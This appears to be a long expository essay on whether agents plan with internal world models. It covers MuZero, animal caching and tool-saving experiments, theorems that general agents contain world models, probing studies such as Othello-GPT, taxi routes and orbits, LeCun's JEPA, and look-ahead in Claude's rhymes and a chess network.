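A planner needs a transition function, but it doesn't have to learn one. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, searched with a simulator that contained the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced its successor, MuZero, which had to learn a substitute for the simulator from its own games. MuZero is probably the clearest case of a machine that plans with a learned model, because its programmers wrote the search procedure and it's easy to see where that procedure uses the model.

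MuZero chooses a move in four stages:

1. It encodes the position. A neural network turns the recent board positions, or the recent screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. It predicts the results of possible moves. A second network takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third network estimates from each hidden state how good the situation is and which moves look promising.
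3. It searches. By applying the second network repeatedly, MuZero builds a tree of imagined continuations, adding one new situation in each simulation. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.
4. It acts. MuZero chooses among the available moves according to how many simulations went through each. Then it observes the real result and starts again.

The search has to divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. In each imagined situation, it follows the move with the highest value of

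Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of simulations that used the move, P is how promising the network thought it was, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is about 1.25. Suppose one move has Q = 0.50 and P = 0.6 after 40 tries, and another has Q = 0.45 and P = 0.3 after 10. Their scores are about 0.63 and 0.69, so the next simulation explores the second move even though its results have been slightly worse so far.

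During training, MuZero predicts rewards, good moves and eventual outcomes for five steps ahead, and is adjusted to bring these predictions closer to what happened and what its search recommended. Nothing requires the hidden state to contain the whole board. MuZero also receives no list of legal moves for imagined positions, but according to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games.

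MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On the 57 Atari games, it had a higher average score than any earlier program, including the best model-free one. On Ms. Pacman, a version trained with model-free Q-learning and no search learned more slowly than the full MuZero and reached a much lower final score.

So MuZero builds representations of positions that haven't occurred and uses them to choose moves, but they aren't always accurate. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions with an extra network that turns hidden states back into boards and screens. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the boards were accurate a few imagined moves ahead but had blurry stones after 20. The Atari screens were worse. In Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, the ball was missing even before MuZero had imagined any moves.

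MuZero still played well, and Guei and colleagues conclude that the search compensates for many of the errors, although very large search trees made play worse. MuZero also encodes the real position afresh before each move, so an error in one search doesn't carry over into the next. An agent that has to keep track of a hidden situation for hours can't correct its errors this way.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a different limitation, found by training dozens of MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and Breakout. The learned models predicted total reward less accurately as the behaviour being evaluated moved away from what the agents had done in training. This limits how far planning can improve on existing behaviour, because the most useful discoveries may involve actions the agent has rarely taken. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem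 by favouring moves that already look promising, which the model tends to predict well.

There is also evidence that MuZero's planning matters more during training than afterwards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that search was most useful for producing better training examples, and that shallow search often did as well as deep search. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that a trained MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's initial choice of action. It seems that the network can learn much of what search finds, as a chess player comes to recognise a tactic they once had to calculate. The system's behaviour may then look planned even though it does very little planning.

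### Jays, apes and ravens

Nobody can read an animal's search procedure in its source code, so researchers have designed tests that they hope a habit would fail.

In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested western scrub-jays, which bury food and come back for it. Over six days, each bird alternated mornings between a room where it got breakfast and one where it didn't. Then, one evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds pine nuts and let them store the nuts in either room. The jays put about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room had served peanuts for breakfast and the other dog kibble, and the jays tended to store each food in the room that had lacked it.

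Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that apes save tools. They taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus, offered each ape two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, and moved the ape to a waiting room for an hour. The apes took a suitable tool with them and brought it back more often than chance would predict. One bonobo and one orangutan also did this after an overnight wait of 14 hours.

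Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar experiment in 2017 with five ravens, which learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. The researchers then removed the box, later offered the ravens the stone among other objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes after the birds had chosen. The ravens chose the stone about 80% of the time, and close to 90% when the delay was 17 hours. They did about as well with a token that they could later exchange for food, although wild ravens don't barter or regularly use tools.

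Johan Lind argued in 2018 that associative learning could produce these results. In his model, an object that regularly comes before food acquires some of the food's value. A raven that has often used a stone to get food will therefore pick the stone over an object that has never led to anything, whether or not it expects to see the box again. Lind's simulated learners, given the same kinds of training as the ravens and apes, made similar choices. The model also explains why a 17-hour delay made so little difference. The bird chooses according to a value it has already learned, so it doesn't need to think about what will happen 17 hours later.

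Defenders of animal planning reply that the jays' breakfasts contained no food they could store, so the jays had never been rewarded for storing food in either room. Critics answered that jays may simply tend to spread each kind of food around. Another reply comes from a version of Mulcahy and Call's experiment in which apes got a reward just for bringing the tool back, with no apparatus in the room. The apes brought it back less often, which counts against the simplest associative explanation, that a reward for carrying the tool is enough.

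The best reply comes from a 2020 study of New Caledonian crows by Markus Boeckle and colleagues. The crows saw an apparatus with food in it, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Each of the two kinds of apparatus needed a different tool. The crows picked the right tool for the one they had seen and ignored other tools that had been useful before. A general liking for useful objects can't explain this. But the sight of the apparatus may still have become a cue for a particular tool. And since the crows had seen the apparatus only minutes earlier, their representation of it may have been cued rather than detached, in Gärdenfors's terms.

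In 2023, Johanni Brea, Clayton (who had led much of the work with jays) and Wulfram Gerstner showed that associative learning combined with a memory for past events was enough to reproduce the results of 28 experiments on food-storing birds. The birds may still plan, but saving something useful is weak evidence of planning when the animal has been rewarded for using it. A test that changes what the animal will need later, as the crow experiment did, is more informative.

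### What capable behaviour reveals

In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, the philosopher Markus Schlosser argues that planning is especially hard to explain without representations. He grants for the sake of argument that thoughts about absent and abstract things might not need them, perhaps because imagining something is a way of re-enacting past experience, but he thinks planning would still be a problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied mathematically whether planning needs an internal model, by asking what must be true of any agent that is good enough at reaching distant goals.

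*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Goals are built from simple conditions, such as reaching a particular state at the next time step or eventually. A goal can require a sequence of conditions in order, and can let the agent choose between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

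The main assumption is about competence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it was trained. It concludes that an observer who knows the agent's choices for different goals can estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

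√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer learns about the agent by offering it choices. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a block successfully 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find that number from the robot's decisions alone. The observer tells the robot to either press the left button and then succeed in at most six of ten attempts to lift the block, or press the right button and then succeed in more than six. More than six successes is the more likely result, at 65%, so a perfectly competent robot presses the right button. If the observer raises the threshold from six to seven, "at most seven" becomes more likely, at 62%, and the robot presses the left button. From this switch, the observer can infer that the gripper's success rate is between about 65% and 74%. Longer series of attempts narrow the range.

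For a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.075 at depth 100. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error at depth 100 could be as large as about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore still have a poor estimate of how often rare events happen.

The result doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about the state immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the desired state. If it prefers pushing a door to pulling it, an observer learns that pushing works better, but not whether it works 90% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract even rough transition probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind. With longer goals, the agent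 has to compare combinations of chances, so its choices depend on how large those chances are.

Real agents are also less consistent than the theorem assumes. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts for more reliable agents.

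Others have since changed the assumptions:

- Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the full state. He also shows that a much smaller set of goals is sufficient for agents that don't act randomly.
- Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a less-than-optimal agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state can't stay within a fixed δ at every depth. They propose checking one transition at a time, such as the login step of a web task. At depth 10 with δ = 0.1, their error limit for a probability of 0.5 is about 0.09 instead of 0.25. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it confirms what an agent has learned about a known environment and doesn't reveal an unknown one.
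- Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that is optimal for just one reward. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, its policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the one it is in, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

The last result shows how little information a specialist agent needs. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, its policy carries about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent's behaviour has to reflect the rest of that description only when the agent is competent at many long goals.

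### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They claim to have proved only that such an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

Suppose an agent chooses its actions from a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal in every situation. An observer could recover the transition probabilities by comparing many entries, as in the gripper example. But the agent reads only one entry each time it acts and predicts nothing, so it doesn't need a model, though whoever filled in the table may have needed one.

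Cifuentes gives a less artificial example. In his proof for agents that can't see the full state, the ideal agent makes one considered choice at the start and then acts at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually get where it needs to go. To make that choice, it has to know enough about the environment to work out which option is more likely to succeed by chance, but it doesn't plan a route. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

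Animals can also have information that plays no part in a particular decision. Seed and colleagues describe starlings that learned to peck a blue key when hungry and a red key when partly fed. The blue key delivered food after 15 seconds and the red one after 10. The timing of their pecks showed that the birds knew both delays accurately. When given a choice, they preferred the blue key despite the longer wait, apparently because its food had come when they needed it more.

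The best argument that capable agents use their models is that the number of possible goals grows too fast with depth for any real system to store an answer for each one. It has to compute its answers from something smaller. The environment with 20 states needs only 1,900 probabilities, and a system that had them and could search could handle any goal. This makes it plausible that training will produce a model and a way of using it, but doesn't prove it, because rules of thumb are small too. The rule of taking all the misplaced blocks down first works for any number of blocks, and an agent with a few hundred such rules might do well enough on the goals it encounters.

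To test whether an agent plans, researchers can block a familiar route or change which outcome is valuable, as Tolman did, and see whether the agent adjusts before it has had time to relearn. An agent that consistently adjusts in situations unlike its training probably works out at least some consequences in advance. An agent that fails may lack a model, or it may have one and search it badly. Researchers can also look inside a neural network for signs that it represents future moves, as they have with networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

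## When a network's internal state counts as a model of the world

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can reconstruct an environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, but the proof doesn't show that the agent contains a model and uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at the network's activations. Most have studied board games, street maps and planets, because they know exactly what a correct model of these would contain.

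### Three grades of evidence

Suppose a network reads the moves of a board game as a list and predicts the next move. Researchers who want to know whether it represents the board can look for three grades of evidence:

1. A probe can read the board from the activations.
2. Changing the activations changes the predicted moves to fit the changed board.
3. The network's answers stay correct when the situation changes in ways that its training did not cover.

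To make a probe, researchers run the network on many games, record the activations x after each move, and train a small classifier to predict from x what is on each square. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results. For one square, its prediction is

softmax(Wx)

where W holds the weights, and softmax turns three totals into probabilities for black, white and empty.

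If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Even if the activations preserved only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the position from that list. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

If editing the activations changes the predicted moves in the right way, the network uses the information encoded in them, at least for that task. It may also have other ways of choosing moves, and it may not use the same information for other tasks.

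A world model should help a network handle new situations, and tests that alter the situation check this most directly. But researchers can try only some alterations, and a network that passes may rely on rules that would fail on others. A failure doesn't show that the network lacks a world model either, because it might represent the new situation correctly and still select a bad action.

### Othello-GPT

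In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as "C4", without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

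At first, linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, a small two-layer network, got 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with a changed colour, and let the network finish its computation. They counted how many of its predicted moves were illegal on the altered board and how many legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Another 1,000 boards could not arise in any legal game, so the network can't have memorised the moves for them. On those boards, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

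Linear probes had failed because of the question they were trained to answer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained them to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. This makes sense in hindsight, since the network predicts moves for both players in turn and the rules are the same for each. An edit now needed only one addition at each layer,

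x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction in the activations that stands for, say, "mine", and α sets the size of the push. This left an average of 0.10 errors. So a failed probe can mean that the researchers chose the wrong categories.

The result from Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on Othello, extends to other designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled boards.

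### Space and time in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world inside language models trained on ordinary text. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models tens of thousands of names, such as "Fenway Park" or "Cleopatra", and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations at the end of each name.

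They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the results were:

| Names | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Places around the world | 0.91 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.89 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 |
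| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.84 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 |

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that the model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then produce the map itself by learning where each country is and putting every Japanese town in the middle of Japan. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than the place itself. Leaving the country out raised this figure from 7% to 16%, which is worse but still far better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents geography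 itself.

There is also some evidence that models use these internal representations. In the smallest Llama-2 model, one neuron's activity varies with release dates. Fixing that activity at different values while the model completed a sentence like "… was written in 19" changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data and found several features that vary smoothly with date and place, so describing the representation of time as a single straight line is probably too simple.

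These results show less than Othello-GPT does. The model presumably recalls the location of Los Angeles from its training, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out a board it may never have encountered. A map also doesn't show what any action would do, and Gurnee and Tegmark call it only an ingredient of a world model.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can make legal moves without representing much about the game. For example, a version of Connect Four could have seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for stricter tests.

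They propose two, for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the network should allow the continuations that are possible from one and not from the other.

To test these, they turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of compass directions, each beginning with a start and a destination. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through a city with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random wandering. All three predicted a legal turn almost every time. Linear probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

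The compression test gave much worse results. The researchers then forced detours by giving each turn a fixed probability of being replaced with a random legal one. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Passed compression test | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
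| Shortest, altered streets | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn puts at least one detour into roughly a third of them. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors in a good map would not explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to accurate routes, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

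The network trained on wandering failed half of the compression tests but still coped with detours, so an imperfect model can evidently be good enough to handle some changes. The two networks had the same size and design, so the difference probably comes from the training data. Wandering reveals more of the street layout than shortest routes, which show only where efficient drivers go. In Othello, a network trained on championship games likewise failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on random games made almost no mistakes.

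The researchers also tested general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, before models routinely wrote out their reasoning.

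### Orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's laws also explained tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar difference in networks by testing what new tasks they could learn. If a network represents the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples to learn a task that depends on them in a simple way.

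They trained a network to predict orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows from the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The network's force predictions for our own solar system were poor. In a larger test with many solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

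Part of the failure seems to come from how the data was encoded. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the trained network still had only a rough map of space, and it is hard to calculate a force without accurate distances.

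Liu and colleagues trained networks on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the training data largely fixed this. What the network represented then depended on how much of the past it could use:

| Past positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
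| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse and extends it, as Kepler might have, whereas given only two positions, it computes the force, as Newton would. The long-history version predicted more accurately, so ordinary training does not favor computing the force.

If a passing star knocked the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the old positions would be wrong, but a calculation from the last two positions could adjust almost at once. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to generalise better for reasons like this, but they didn't test it. They also relied on probes alone, and had to know about forces and ellipses in advance to look for them.

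### One model or many local rules

Vafa and colleagues conclude from the orbit results that the network behaves as if it had rules of thumb for particular tasks. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by examining networks that play Othello or do arithmetic. On this reading, the network has many rules that each cover a small part of the problem, but no single representation that they all share.

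Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT uses a rule to identify empty squares. It checks which squares already appear in the list of moves, and its first layer is nearly enough for this. In the second half of a game, the network also often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the full board. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the representation and the shortcut seem to coexist.

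A probe can be accurate even if the network relies on local rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board from a one-layer Othello network. One layer leaves little room to update the board move by move, so the network probably estimates each square from a few informative moves.

The experiments with impossible boards don't settle the matter either. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through that square, so separate rules for each line would work on impossible boards too.

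In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The boards often had mistakes, but they usually had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks seem to have recovered enough of the board for their original task, but not much more.

One model differs from many rules partly in degree. A street map is also a collection of local facts, since each line records only that one corner connects to another. It works as a map because the facts agree, so someone who reaches a corner by an unusual route can still use it. To judge whether a network has a model, it is therefore useful to ask how far its rules agree with each other.

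One way to find out would be to make a single edit to a network's internal state and check its effect on several tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to report which player had more discs, whether black had more of its discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and whether black had more discs along the edges. If all these answers come from one board representation, flipping an edge disc with Nanda's method should change all of them correctly. If they come from separate rules, only some would change. Researchers could also test a network in a larger world than the one it was trained on. After training on five blocks, a network that has learned how blocks stack should be able to handle a sixth, but one that has learned only rules about particular arrangements may not.

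### Language models trained to plan

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tried this with a language model. They trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to solve problems with three to five blocks, as well as a simple delivery problem with packages and an aeroplane. One group of copies learned from optimal plans, another from random walks (sequences of random legal actions), and a third from random walks that never returned to an earlier arrangement.

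Nearly all the plans for new problems of the same size were correct. Linear probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed action was legal. They decoded the arrangement itself less successfully, always detecting whether the hand was empty but often failing to identify which block was on which.

The researchers then checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one, and gave it problems with up to ten blocks. The results for blocks were:

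| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Every legal action ranked above illegal ones | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Optimal | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The model trained on plain random walks was by far the best at separating legal from illegal actions on familiar problems, but it reached no goals on problems with six or more blocks. More than half of its plans still contained only legal actions, and the probes still worked. The model had learned something about which actions were legal, but not how to reach a goal on these larger problems. Plain random walks often double back, so they contain few examples of reaching a distant arrangement.

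Although the probes also worked on the models trained on optimal plans, those models ranked actions badly. Their activations distinguished legal from illegal actions, but this hardly affected the probabilities of any action except the one they were about to choose. Emami and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so nobody knows whether the states the probes found affect planning. They also note that much larger models may behave differently.

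### LeCun's argument for a different architecture

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong place to look for world models. He left Meta in 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, that works on an alternative. ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) quotes his definition of a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He has developed his case since *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and it runs roughly as follows:

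1. An agent that plans has to predict the consequences of its actions.
2. Training on the next token rewards likely text, which doesn't give a network the ability to make such predictions.
3. Text contains too little information about the physical world, and video contains too much unpredictable detail for a network to predict every pixel.
4. Agents therefore need a different architecture, which predicts abstract representations of what will happen and uses them to plan.

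If someone pushes a cup off a table, a system that predicts pixels has to get every reflection right. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), only has to predict a representation in which the cup is on the floor. MuZero's hidden states work in a similar way. A network trained like this could learn to represent everything identically, which would make its predictions perfect but useless, so the training needs a safeguard against this.

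The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict representations of the missing parts. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a second network how a robot arm's actions change those representations. The system plans toward a goal that it receives as an image. It uses its model to predict the results of many possible action sequences and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action in that sequence, then plans again from a new image of the scene.

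V-JEPA 2 picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in about 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that had not supplied any training data. As with MuZero, the designers built the search, so the system does use predictions to choose actions. But for these tasks people also gave it pictures of the intermediate steps, so it only had to plan a short way ahead. Later work has focused on simplifying the training. LeJEPA (2025), by Balestriero and LeCun, prevents different inputs from getting identical representations by forcing the representations to spread out in a fixed pattern.

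The first premise is mostly right for agents that have to handle many distant goals, though a narrower agent can do well with habits. LeCun's claim about next-token training is too strong. Othello-GPT learned only by predicting next tokens, yet it computes how each move changes the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a network that always knows exactly which tokens can come next has fully recovered that world's structure. So next-token training can in principle produce a world model, at least for worlds like these. But LeCun is right that good prediction doesn't guarantee one, because a network can predict tokens almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the structure, as the taxi routes show.

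Next-token training can also teach a model to predict the consequences of actions. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models in simulated worlds where the models had to combine items according to recipes. Models that learned to write out the state each action would produce did better on long plans than models that learned to predict only the actions.

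LeCun also argues against next-token prediction on the grounds that small errors build up as a model writes. The orbit experiments suggest that this problem isn't specific to tokens. Before Liu and colleagues added noise to the training data, their networks were more prone to runaway errors when they predicted coordinates directly than when they chose from a fixed list of tokens.

The premise about text is harder to judge. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. Llama-2's map shows that text carries a surprising amount of geography, but it isn't evidence that text conveys how a cup behaves when someone grips it. The premise is therefore more convincing for robots than for programming or chess, where text can record everything that matters. The orbit network's 7,000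 bins also support LeCun's view that tokens are an awkward way to represent physical space. But many current language models also train on images, so the objection doesn't apply to them in its original form.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion about architecture would not follow. Liu and colleagues kept the basic transformer design and got the network to represent forces by changing its input, its training target and how far back it could look. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers. LeCun mainly proposes a different training target and an explicit planner, and developers could combine either with a language model.

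It is also unclear whether training on video gives a network a more coherent model than training on text. A fair comparison would put V-JEPA 2 through a test like the taxi detours. Researchers could fill a cup with sand, or glue it to the table, and see whether the system's predictions change after it first fails to lift the cup.

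## Looking ahead inside a network before anything is written

Othello-GPT represents the current board, but a planner also has to represent what hasn't happened yet. A network looks ahead when its activations represent a later state or word and that representation affects what it does now. This can happen within a forward pass, before the network writes or does anything that would show it.

Planning and habit can produce the same text. When a language model writes a rhyming line of verse, it may have picked the rhyme first and built the line to reach it, or it may have written words that often come before a convenient rhyme and picked the rhyme only when it got there.

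As with the Othello board, an accurate probe doesn't prove that a network plans ahead. The probe may predict the network's next few actions only because the network behaves predictably.

Researchers can test whether a model looks ahead by editing its representation of the future item without changing the input. Suppose a model's activations represent "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, and researchers replace it with "green". If the model looks ahead, the words before the rhyme should change to suit "green". If those words come from a habit triggered by the earlier text, which hasn't changed, they should stay the same.

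### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made edits of this kind to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic first guessed that the model had written this word by word, without much forethought.

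A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. To get round this, the researchers trained a second network that approximates the first using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a rhyme sound. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". The trace suggested this sequence:

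1. At the end of the first line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for rhymes with "it".
2. At the line break, these activated features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promoted features for making a comparison, which helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the second line.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features raised the probability of "rabbit" itself.

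This was only a hypothesis about Claude, because the trace was made on the approximate network. The researchers tested it by editing Claude's own activations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed to fit. They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This affected the last word only when they made the edit at the line break.

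They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the unedited model continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it described the moon lighting "the path of a lone white rabbit". The edit overrode the rhyme with "light", but both new lines still led sensibly to the inserted word. If the ending had depended only on the first line, the model would have written "night" again.

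So the model represents a word it hasn't written yet and chooses earlier words that lead to it, which Lindsey and colleagues call backward planning. This planning is modest, since the target was seven words away and, although "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, there is no evidence that the model worked out a line for each and compared them. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed such features in the other poems or the model sometimes improvises.

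The finding extends beyond one Claude model. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) introduced simpler tests for use on many models. Steering a model's activations earlier in the text could change which rhyme it later produced, or its answer to a question.

### A chess network's third move

Researchers had already found look-ahead in a network that plays chess. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible moves, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied only the network that suggests moves. This network takes a position as input and, in one forward pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for each legal move. Even without search, its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600.

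In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move two turns later. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it picks the knight move. This is easy to test because the network processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes tokens.

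The researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered board. Then they ran it on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move,

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the network gives it. Replacing the activations for the third move's destination, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. That is enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

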